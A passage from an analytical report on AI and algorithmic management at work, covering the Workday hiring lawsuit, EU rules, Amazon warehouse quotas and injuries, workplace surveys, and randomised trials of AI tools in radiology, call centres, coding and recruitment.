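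The plaintiffs now want the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings of 10 November 2026, which oppose those classes and ask the judge to break up the age collective. Workday argues that it only sells software, that employers choose and configure the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

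Two of Workday's arguments concern the same steps ProPublica took. The first is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The data from Workday contain no ages, so nobody can yet split the scores by age group. The second is that applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features did no harm. Most applications fail everywhere, so a tool could change who gets the few interviews while nearly every applicant still reported a rejection. A better test would compare the ages of applicants who advanced at the two sets of employers, which requires the missing age data.

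### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates these systems according to the decisions they are used for. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes ranking job applicants (whether from written applications or AI-run interviews), monitoring employees, assessing people for credit or public benefits, and some predictions of reoffending. Developers of systems for these uses must manage risks, check their training data, document the system and allow for human oversight. The phone company's churn score would not be on the list, although it works in much the same way as a credit score.

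The list is based on how a system is used, so an employer who uses a chatbot to rank CVs falls under the same rules as one who buys an older scoring model. Workday's defence would also be harder to make, because the Act puts duties on the developer as well as on the organisation that uses the system.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. For now, rejected applicants in Europe have to rely mainly on older laws on discrimination and data protection.

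### Systems and effects that audits miss

The audited systems are probably not typical. ProPublica could examine COMPAS because Florida gives the public access to records, and Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital that held the scores. Wang and colleagues say that knowledge of how well these systems predict is patchy because companies disclose so little. Even a government may not know which systems it uses. A state audit criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The known failures could therefore be the worst cases, because they attracted attention, or better than average, because somebody gave outsiders access.

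Audits also don't measure the effects on the people who used to make the decisions. Upstart, an online lender, told customers that software alone handled 73% of its loans, and the makers of Velogica, which assesses applicants for life insurance, said that human underwriters saw fewer than 5% of applications. Wang and colleagues quote both figures as sales claims. Insurance underwriters were near the top of Frey and Osborne's list of jobs that computers could take over, so these systems may have affected employment as well as applicants. But an auditor who compares scores with outcomes by race or sex would also need the insurer's payroll records to find out whether it dismissed its underwriters, moved them to difficult cases or sold more policies with the same staff.

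## Surveys and fieldwork: workers managed by algorithms

Software has changed the jobs of warehouse workers who fetch items from shelves by taking over part of their supervisors' work. It calculates how many people a shift needs, assigns each worker items to fetch and identifies those who have fallen behind. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. Software that estimates risk can take an insurance underwriter's job because estimating risk is most of that job. In the warehouse, the displaced tasks, in the economists' terms, belong to the supervisor. The worker still does all of her own tasks, because the software can't take items off a shelf, so her exposure score would not reflect the change.

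### The loop in a warehouse

The most detailed account of such a system is the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), which covers Amazon's American warehouses. It presents the results of an eighteen-month investigation by the committee's majority staff, under Senator Bernie Sanders. Amazon rejects the report's conclusions.

*Packaging Pain*, by the American workers' rights group NELP, describes a system that tells a worker where to walk and which item to take. She scans each item, and the system calculates three measures from the times of her scans. Her rate is the number of items she handles in an hour. Her "takt time" is the number of seconds between scans, which some workstations show on a timer that restarts with every item. Her idle time is any time when the system has no record of her working.

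Workers told the committee about expected rates of up to 450 items an hour when picking from containers and 600 packages an hour, or one every six seconds, at a heat-sealing machine. One man had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, including time spent stretching, using the toilet or waiting for someone to fix a machine. Targets vary with the building, the season and the volume of orders, which may be why Amazon says it has no "fixed quotas". In a 2020 letter to members of Congress, it described "target performance expectations" instead.

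At the end of the loop, the software ranks people who do the same job and automatically warns the slowest 5%. Further warnings can lead to dismissal. Amazon told the committee that this applies only to a minority of its warehouse workers, all of them entry-level staff who have worked at least 160 hours.

A cut-off of this kind keeps workers under pressure however fast they work. If 400 pickers all speed up by a tenth, the same 20 are still the slowest. In October 2020 Amazon sent the warnings only to people working at less than half their expected rate, so in a warehouse where everyone kept up, no one would have received a warning. The committee does not know whether this condition still applies.

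Very little of this requires machine learning. A database could have counted scans and ranked people decades ago. Prediction matters earlier, when a company forecasts its orders and works out the staff and pace it needs to meet them. Critics who blame predictive AI for the whole system therefore overstate its role, since the hand-held scanner may have contributed more.

### Setting the price of a delivery

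A delivery platform can run the same loop without a building, through an app that tracks a courier's location, offers her jobs, records her customers' ratings and can block her account. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign their tasks, set their pay and fire them. The practice began in food delivery and ride-hailing and has spread to cleaning, care work and translation.

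Amazon's warehouse pickers earn an hourly wage whatever their scan times, but a delivery platform can set a new price for each job and base it on a prediction about the courier. Suppose a delivery is worth €7 to the platform, and its software estimates that one courier has an 80% chance of accepting the job for €5 and a 40% chance of accepting it for €4. The expected profit is 0.8 × €2, or €1.60, at the higher price and 0.4 × €3, or €1.20, at the lower, so the platform offers €5. A second courier has accepted almost everything this week, so the software estimates a 90% chance that she will accept €5 and a 70% chance that she will accept €4. The expected profits are now €1.80 and €2.10, so the platform offers her €4, which is less than the first courier was offered for the same delivery, because she seems to need the work more.

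These figures are invented. A platform might instead predict only the demand in each district and pay everyone there the same. A courier can't tell which method a platform uses from her own offers, which are the only ones she sees, or from her earnings. The blog post *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026) quotes a rider at a trade-union meeting in Cyprus whose work paid €8 to €10 an hour before tax. Personalised pay could produce that figure, but so could a flat fee per delivery combined with too many riders waiting for orders. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need the offers that many couriers received for similar jobs at the same time. The platform holds those records, and couriers could reconstruct only part of them by pooling their own.

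### How many workplaces use it

Outside the platforms, the best figures on employers come from a survey for the OECD, published in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). Between June and August 2024, interviewers telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries, all at firms with at least 20 employees, and asked about 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%. More than three quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15.

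OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* uses a very broad definition, which includes software that only collects data about workers. Many of the tools contain no AI, and a firm that only records working hours electronically counts as an adopter. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had tools that instruct workers and 67% had tools that monitor them, but only 35% had tools that evaluate them. The evaluation tools come closest to the ranking and warnings at Amazon.

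The numbers are also lower when researchers survey workers rather than managers. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries for *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*. Software monitored the working hours of 37% of workers and automatically allocated the working time of 24%. Only about 2% were subject to every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management that the survey identified.

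That 2% reported more stress and less autonomy than other workers. So did another 7%, mostly in industries such as mining, transport and logistics, who had their location tracked by employers and their work directed by software. A further 9%, most often in finance and insurance, had software that monitored their activity and evaluated their performance, but their working conditions were not significantly worse. Software that rates workers may therefore affect them less than software that sets the order and timing of physical work. But the survey compares different people at one point in time, so the jobs themselves may explain some of the difference. Driving a lorry to a deadline, for example, was already stressful before employers tracked lorries.

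In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the software improved their decisions, mainly because they had more information and could decide faster and with more freedom. Nearly two thirds of those who used it also had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, followed by being unable to follow the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health, both at 27%. Managers were already reporting unclear accountability, supposedly the typical problem of AI agents, in 2024, when most of their software was much simpler.

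Across the six countries, 23% of managers reported tools that reward good performance and 14% reported tools that punish poor performance. The gap may be real, but the managers were describing their own management to an interviewer by phone, so they had an obvious reason to report rewards more readily than punishments.

### Speed and injuries

American employers file injury records with the federal safety regulator, which gives them less room to make themselves look good. The Senate committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. *Failure To Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, puts the company's rate of serious injury in 2024 at nearly twice that of other warehouses. But Amazon also differs from other firms in its buildings, robots and mix of goods, so these gaps don't measure the effect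 of its management software.

In 2020, Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study, examined 42 variables that might affect injuries and found that people who worked faster were at greater risk. At some sites, a worker's risk doubled after her first warning for being slow. The study suggested that stress and fear of dismissal were the cause. Another explanation is that some workers were already hurt, so they slowed down and got a warning before they reported the injury.

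Amazon also paused automatic speed warnings in March 2020, and the analysts concluded that this had helped to reduce injuries. This is better evidence because the pause applied to all workers, not just slow ones. But in the same month, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon also stopped monitoring work rates and gave staff unlimited unpaid leave, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in injuries was due to the pause in warnings.

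According to the committee, Amazon's leaders rejected a proposal to keep the pause because it might affect productivity. Amazon replied that the study was unsound and that the company had never used it, and cited a ruling by a Washington state judge who had considered the study. A spokesperson told ABC News that a second team had reviewed the findings and judged them invalid (*Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*). The committee says this team blamed the injuries on workers' "frailty".

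Independent researchers Brad Greenwood, Gordon Burtch and Kiron Ravindran compared 141 Amazon warehouses using annual records from 2016 to 2020. Studying a single company removes some of the differences between companies. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that sites with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries, those that keep people off work, and 77% more of the less severe ones, such as strains. At those rates, total injuries rise wherever a site without robots has more than about half as many minor injuries as severe ones. Amazon says that its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time injuries in 2022, but that is a later year, and a simple comparison of two groups of sites could also reflect newer buildings at the robotic sites.

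Greenwood and his co-authors also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites found the job less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times as high as at older sites. The robots removed the walking, and higher targets filled the time saved. The study can't separate the effect of the robots from that of the software that sets the targets, and workers experience both at once.

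In a 2023 university survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, 41% said they had been injured at work, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety* (2023). The survey's own report, the Center for Urban Economic Development's *Pain Points* (2023), puts the injury rate at 53% among workers who felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time. It also found that 60% of respondents experienced more monitoring than in previous jobs, while 9% experienced less. Injured people may remember more pressure, so the difference between 41% and 53% could overstate the effect of pace.

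Nearly all of this detailed evidence concerns Amazon, whose warehouses may be worse than others or may simply have attracted more investigators. Researchers who want to study pace and injuries at other companies need either the employer's permission or leaked files. The evidence on Amazon also has gaps. The Senate committee heard from almost 500 workers, but they chose to come forward, and injured workers had more reason to do so. Amazon gave the committee 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff, and did not hand over the first Soteria report.

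### Testing the employers' case

Employers say that these systems make work safer, treat people more consistently and put them where they are needed. Amazon reports that its worldwide rate of recordable injuries fell by 43% in the six years to 2025, and its rate of injuries causing time off by 70%. If, as the Soteria analysts found, injuries fell when the company suspended disciplining workers over their speed in 2020, the drop in recordable injuries would probably be smaller if measured from that year. Amazon also spent more than $2.5 billion on safety over the period, including equipment and training, so the rates alone don't show what caused the improvement.

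Some of the best evidence for the safety argument comes from internal Amazon studies that the company's critics cite. In a pilot at one warehouse in 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job, and injuries to muscles and joints fell by half. Output fell from 300 items an hour to 260 but ended above its starting level. *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes another study, Project Elderwand, which estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before her risk of a back injury rose. If each item takes one movement and she has an hour's break, that is about 216 items an hour, compared with a rate of 282 in Amazon documents from 2020.

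The system that flags slow workers could therefore also alert a worker to stop at 1,940. The committee found that Amazon never imposed that limit, and it saw no evidence that the company made the pilot permanent, although Amazon says it has introduced some job rotation. The data can protect workers only if the employer is willing to use it to slow the pace of work.

The argument about consistency is strongest where human supervisors see very little of the work. Suppose a manager at the phone company listens to five of an employee's 400 calls each month. If the employee handles a tenth of her calls badly, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the manager hears only good ones, so two equally good employees can easily get different reviews. Software that scores all 400 calls removes this luck, but if it marks down an accent, it does so in every call, and a larger sample won't average the mistake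 away.

Managers disagree about whether the tools reduce bias. In the OECD survey, American managers commonly thought that they did, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase. A rule can also be bad even when it is applied consistently, as with the scan timer, which treats a trip to the toilet the same way for everybody.

### Graded conversations and software that manages managers

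Language models have made it possible to apply the warehouse loop to conversations. Older software could time a call, measure its silences or search it for forbidden words. A language model can summarise the call and grade it against written criteria, such as whether the employee apologised before explaining the refund policy. An employer can change the criteria overnight without collecting new training data.

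The large surveys classify management tools by what managers do with them, so they don't treat the use of language models as a new kind of control. One of the 15 tools in the OECD survey is monitoring the "content or tone" of conversations, calls or emails, and a manager would give the same answer whether the firm uses a keyword search or a language model. Firms in Europe were less likely to have this tool than tools that record working time or speed. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues do ask about chatbots, but as something that workers use, separately from the software that manages them. This classification is sensible and allows comparisons over time, but it means that neither survey could detect a difference between the effects of predictive and generative AI on the workers they are used to manage.

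The closest evidence on scored calls comes from the 9% of EU workers whose activity was monitored and evaluated by software. Their working conditions were not significantly worse, but they do many kinds of office work, so the average could hide a bad result for call centres. Freelancers who work through online platforms face closer surveillance. In a survey described in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, two thirds of them said their communications were monitored, and half said their screens were. Neither result shows how grading by a language model affects workers. The better-known call-centre experiment tested a different use of language models, an assistant that suggested replies to workers.

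Agents could take over more of the supervisor's job because they can take actions such as assigning work. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), an announcement on Amazon's own site, calls Project Eluna an "agentic" model that helps warehouse operators make better-informed decisions. Under the stricter definitions, a system that advises a person and leaves the decision to them would not count as an agent.

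Amazon's staffing software shows how a company can move from recommending decisions to enforcing them. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese news report summarising a Business Insider investigation, says that Amazon is testing software that decides which post each warehouse worker should fill. Some managers ignored its recommendations or asked engineers to switch the automation off, because they wanted to keep more people in their own areas or thought the software misjudged how many they needed. According to internal papers, recommendations were not enough, and enforcement was the goal for 2026. Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the story was wrong, that it was testing the system at only a few American sites, and that managers still made the final decisions.

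One of the papers argues that Amazon cannot measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers follow it. This is partly right, because a plan cannot be tested fairly if nobody carries it out. But if managers always had to follow the algorithm, Amazon would have no decisions of theirs to compare it with. To find out whether the software plans better than managers do, Amazon would have to enforce the software's plans on some randomly chosen shifts and leave the rest to the managers.

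If Amazon goes ahead, software will give supervisors instructions and record when they don't follow them, as it already does with pickers. The tool may be new, but the warehouse uses the same method for scan times, measuring departures from a plan and then discouraging them.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's main response is the Platform Work Directive, which governments adopted in October 2024 with only Germany abstaining. Its rules on employment status presume that a courier is an employee when the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees can claim the minimum wage and sick pay, which many platform workers lack.

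The directive will also give workers the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A courier whose app blocks her account could ask why and have a person look at the case. How much the review helps depends on the reviewer, and the hospital doctors who could overrule a biased risk score corrected very little of its bias.

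A Finnish survey published by FEPS, a centre-left think tank, concluded that algorithmic management need not harm workers if they know how their employer uses it. Fewer than half of the respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three countries the day before (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia), and the fourth appears to be Lithuania. The others risk fines. Their couriers gain little in the meantime, because a directive binds governments, and workers generally cannot enforce it against a private company until their government writes it into national law.

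Germany had no draft bill in early November. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, point to a problem there that the presumption of employment doesn't solve. Food-delivery platforms can use riders who work for subcontractors, so a rider may already be an employee, but not of the company whose app directs her. The chamber that represents the German states has suggested making platforms employ their riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree.

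The directive covers only platforms, so it does not protect an ordinary warehouse employee managed by the same kind of software. The AI Act's postponed duties will cover software that monitors employees, but only if it is AI. A warehouse scan timer with a fixed cut-off may therefore fall outside both laws.

Some American states regulate the pace of work. New York passed a law on warehouse quotas in 2022, and California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over its quotas in June 2024, less than the company made in profit every hour and a half in 2023. These laws don't need to define AI, because they apply to quotas whether a forecasting model, an agent or a human supervisor sets them.

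## Workplace experiments: what happens when workers are given AI

Researchers can measure the effect of an AI tool by randomly choosing which employees get it. The two groups will then be alike on average in skill, experience and everything else. As *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains, this lets researchers attribute later differences to the tool. Comparing employees who choose to use the tool with those who don't can't isolate its effect, because the most skilled or enthusiastic people may be the first to try it.

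Firms often give a new tool to some staff before others, perhaps because they have too few trainers. Researchers can use this staggered rollout to compare people who have the tool with people still waiting for it. Suppose the first group goes from 20 to 26 calls a day while the second goes from 18 to 20. Researchers would then attribute four of the first group's six extra calls to the tool. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have improved equally without the tool. If managers gave the tool to fast learners first, the estimate is too high. Random assignment avoids this problem.

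### Machine predictions for radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients of Stanford's hospital from chest X-rays. (They are a different team from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb.) Each radiologist diagnosed some patients from the X-ray alone, some with a predictive model's estimate of the probability of each disease, some with the patient's history, and some with both. Few chest diseases have a definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

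The AI model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% of the way towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took 4% longer. Having the patient's history, which the model was not given, reduced their errors by 4%.

The average hides two opposite effects. The model's estimates helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to the way radiologists combined the model's evidence with their own. In simplified form, their account is

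new odds = old odds × Lᵇ

Here L is the factor by which the model's estimate should multiply the odds of disease, and b is the weight the radiologist gives it. Ideally b is 1, and L reflects only what the model adds to her own reading.

Suppose she sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 1, or 50%. The model also reports a high probability, which would multiply the odds by 9 if it were independent evidence. But the model's estimate is based on the same shadow, so it adds nothing, and she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as independent and trusts it fully, she goes to 9 to 1, or 90%. If she underrates the model and gives it half weight, she multiplies the odds by 3 and ends at 75%, which is still too high.

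The radiologists both underrated the model and counted the same evidence twice. Only the double counting could have made them worse by itself, because radiologists who merely underrated the model would still have moved in the right direction, just not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement would send most cases to either the model alone or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who has seen the model's answer. That conclusion is awkward for laws and hospitals that rely on a person to check a prediction.

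The radiologists knew this model only from instructions and fifty example cases, so practice might have helped. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as software that detects blood clots in the lungs was introduced in stages. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the software or just stopped questioning it, and the rate of agreement can't distinguish the two. Patients' mortality did not change, which rules out a large rise in deaths but would not reveal most missed clots.

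In the same hospitals, the number of scans rose by 16%, while the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. If both figures cover the same scans, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading them in a given month. Radiologists did not get faster at each scan, so the change probably came from how the hospitals divided the work. The other radiologists may have read different kinds of scan.

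### The call-centre assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of the subject, uses records from a large American software company. The company introduced a generative AI tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. Its support staff, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. A chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong.

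The tool's maker started with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on past support chats. These were labelled with how long they took and whether they solved the problem, and chats by top performers counted for more. The tool monitored each new conversation and showed the employee suggested replies and links to technical documents. It had learned, for example, that customers reacted well to "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". The employee could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and on average staff followed 38% of them. The tool made no suggestions on topics with too few past chats.

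Colleagues on the same team got the AI tool in different months because only two people trained staff to use it and the company had paid for a limited number of places. The records cover 5,172 people, of whom 1,636 had the tool at some point. People with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 solved by people who never got it, but those who got the tool had already been solving 2.0 an hour before it arrived. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each person's record, growing experience and the time of year, the gain was 0.3 problems an hour, or 15%.

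The weakest fifth of staff solved 36% more problems an hour with the tool, while the strongest fifth showed no gain. People in their first month improved most, and those with more than a year in the job didn't get faster. New employees with the tool were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that colleagues without it took eight to ten months to reach. The quality of service from the best staff fell slightly, perhaps because they accepted adequate suggestions where they would once have written better replies.

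This pattern is what one would expect if the tool passed on the habits of the best staff, since they already had those habits. Two comparisons of staff messages also support this explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software to rate how similar the messages of strong and weak staff were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among people with the tool and stayed flat among those without it. For comparison, one strong employee's messages from before the tool scored 0.67 against the same person's messages from after it. Most of the increase came from weaker staff, who changed their writing more than strong staff did.

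The other check uses periods when the tool broke down. Staff still finished chats faster than before they had the tool, which suggests they had learned from its suggestions and were not only copying them. The gain was larger for those who had used the tool longer, but only people who had followed the suggestions closely from the start kept this advantage. The size of the effect is uncertain because breakdowns were rare and may have coincided with unusual questions, but this is still better evidence of learning than most workplace studies have.

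The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, where it shortened chats by 14%. It shortened chats about the most common questions, such as those about payroll, by about 10%, presumably because even novices knew the answers. So the tool was most useful where it provided information employees lacked, rather than where it had the most information to draw on.

Managers chose who got the AI first, and they seem to have chosen better workers. Comparing each worker's performance before and after getting the AI corrects for much of this, but it would not correct for managers choosing people they could tell were about to improve. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 people, but the researchers could not identify its control group.

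The gain may not have lasted for the workers. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of the workers' pay, and said that firms commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. Workers at Amazon's robotic warehouses also said that higher targets took up the time the machines saved.

### A randomised test at Alibaba

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a similar assistant with random assignment. The workers in the study handled refunds, returns and late deliveries by chat for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Two of the six researchers work for Alibaba.

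Not everyone with access used the assistant, so Ni and colleagues estimate the effects of access and use separately. In a hypothetical example, if access shortened chats by 3% on average and half the staff used the assistant, use would shorten them by 6%, provided that access had no effect on those who didn't use it. Without random assignment, users' chats might have been shorter because the users were already faster workers.

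Staff with the assistant finished chats sooner and got better ratings from customers. But customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. An employer who looked only at ratings would have overestimated how much the assistant helped solve customers' problems.

Weaker staff again gained most. The ratings of the best fifth fell, and more of their customers came back for further help. A similar decline in the call-centre study could have been partly chance, since people who have just had their best months tend to slip, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it. At Alibaba, the control group included equally good staff who would have slipped too, so the comparison accounts for this. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted people who were skilled at juggling several chats, because they spent longer away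 from each customer when they used it.

### Trials of writing, consulting and coding

The early laboratory trials gave people made-up tasks. In an online experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), ChatGPT made professional writing faster and better, and weaker writers gained most. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 to management consultants. According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, the trial involved 758 people at Boston Consulting Group, and those who started below average improved by 43%. But consultants could do worse with the model than without it on tasks beyond its abilities.

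*Vibe Coding* (2026) recounts the first coding trial, in which GitHub's own researchers asked 95 developers to write a small web server, a single exercise of about two hours. Those with GitHub's assistant Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types, finished 55.8% faster, a figure that sellers of coding tools quoted for years. A later trial by Cui and colleagues covered 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) puts the average gain at 26%, mostly among juniors, with little or none for senior developers who knew their code well. Two members of Cui's team worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

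The second result is less than half the first, although *Vibe Coding* describes it as roughly half. The first figure measures time saved, while the second measures extra output. Someone who produces 26% more in the same hours spends about 21% less time on each piece of work, whereas half the first figure would be 28%. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. An assistant is better suited to writing a small program from scratch than to changing an old system that thousands of people depend on.

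### METR's trials with experienced programmers

A trial run from February to June 2025 had the opposite result. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, describes this trial and a later attempt to repeat it. Experienced programmers listed the tasks they planned to do on open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to read and reuse. They could use AI on some of these tasks, chosen at random. The trial therefore compared each programmer's work with and without AI, on tasks they would have done anyway.

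Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, mostly with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) notes that the developers nevertheless believed AI had made them 20% more productive. That misjudgement may be the trial's most lasting result, because much other evidence on AI at work comes from asking people how much it helps them.

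Inexperience with the tool may explain part of the slowdown. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that the only developer who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours was 38% faster with it, though one person is weak evidence. The developers' close knowledge of their own projects may also have played a part, since people who knew their projects very well gained least in Cui and colleagues' trial too.

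METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original group and by 4% for the new one, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR calls them unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one person completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem.

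If developers keep the tasks that AI speeds up most out of a trial, the result can greatly understate the time saved. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI cuts five of them to nine hours each and the other five to two hours each, the total saving is 45%. If she keeps the last five out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the true gain.

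*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that, among the tasks remaining in the data, AI sped up those that developers had expected it to shorten substantially by 12%, compared with 6% overall. So the developers could tell where AI would help, though the help was modest. The tasks they held back may have been the ones with very large time savings.

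METR has since tried other measures. It used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 records of its staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026 would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times across seven people. These figures cover only tasks that people chose to give the agent, including some they might never have done otherwise. A researcher who builds a chart in ten minutes that would once have taken two days has saved that time only if she would have built it anyway. METR therefore asked 349 technical workers in a survey how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked.

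### Coding agents in ordinary use

Fewer programmers are willing to work without AI, so the larger recent studies rely on records rather than experiments. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with data on which AI tools they used. They matched each new user of a tool with similar developers and compared their later activity. Tools that complete code as someone types raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

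Developers produced more code with AI, but the increase in software reaching users was much smaller. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, developers with AI tools started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in four app stores, but total downloads did not rise. Quartz (2026) reports that developers working alongside AI agents produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more finished releases.

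Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the steps that people still do, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate how easily AI can stand in for human effort with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which comes out at 0.25, a low value. If AI's contribution A and the human contribution H start at 1 and matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 implies

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising A by 180%, to 2.8, while people do the same as before raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The example assumes equal weights, but its result is close to the observed 30%. It also implies that the gains could jump once agents can review and test code.

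Developers choose when to start using an agent, and someone who has just begun a busy project has good reason to start then. Matching can't fully remove this bias, which would inflate the figures for code more than those for releases, since the project might take months to finish. Who writes the code also affects the figures, because a count of saved changes rises if an agent merely divides the same work into smaller pieces.

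A better model may not help much while the human steps stay the same. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports the finding in its title, and points out that earlier randomised trials could not test the effect of a better model because they compared AI with no AI.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago used the release of Cursor's agent in November 2024 as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researcher's control that affects some organisations more than others. The study covered 1,000 organisations and 86,665 developers, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Organisations accepted 39% more proposed code changes after they got the agent, according to Plushcap's summary of Cursor's own post. Organisations accept changes before they release them, so this result is compatible with the much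 smaller effect on releases that Demirer and colleagues found.

### An AI interviewer

The largest experiment with agents outside programming concerns recruitment. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer-service posts in the Philippines, much like those in the call-centre study. Human recruiters then reviewed every applicant's interview and test score and decided whom to hire.

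Applicants in the AI interview group were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. All three figures are based on everyone who applied. Because the last two are nearly equal, people who started work after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for 30 days as other recruits. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* attributes the result to the AI being better at drawing out information that matters for hiring.

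The agent took over the interviewing and left the judgement to the recruiters. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, and that technical faults disrupted roughly 7% of the AI interviews. Even so, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, some perhaps because they could book an earlier time.

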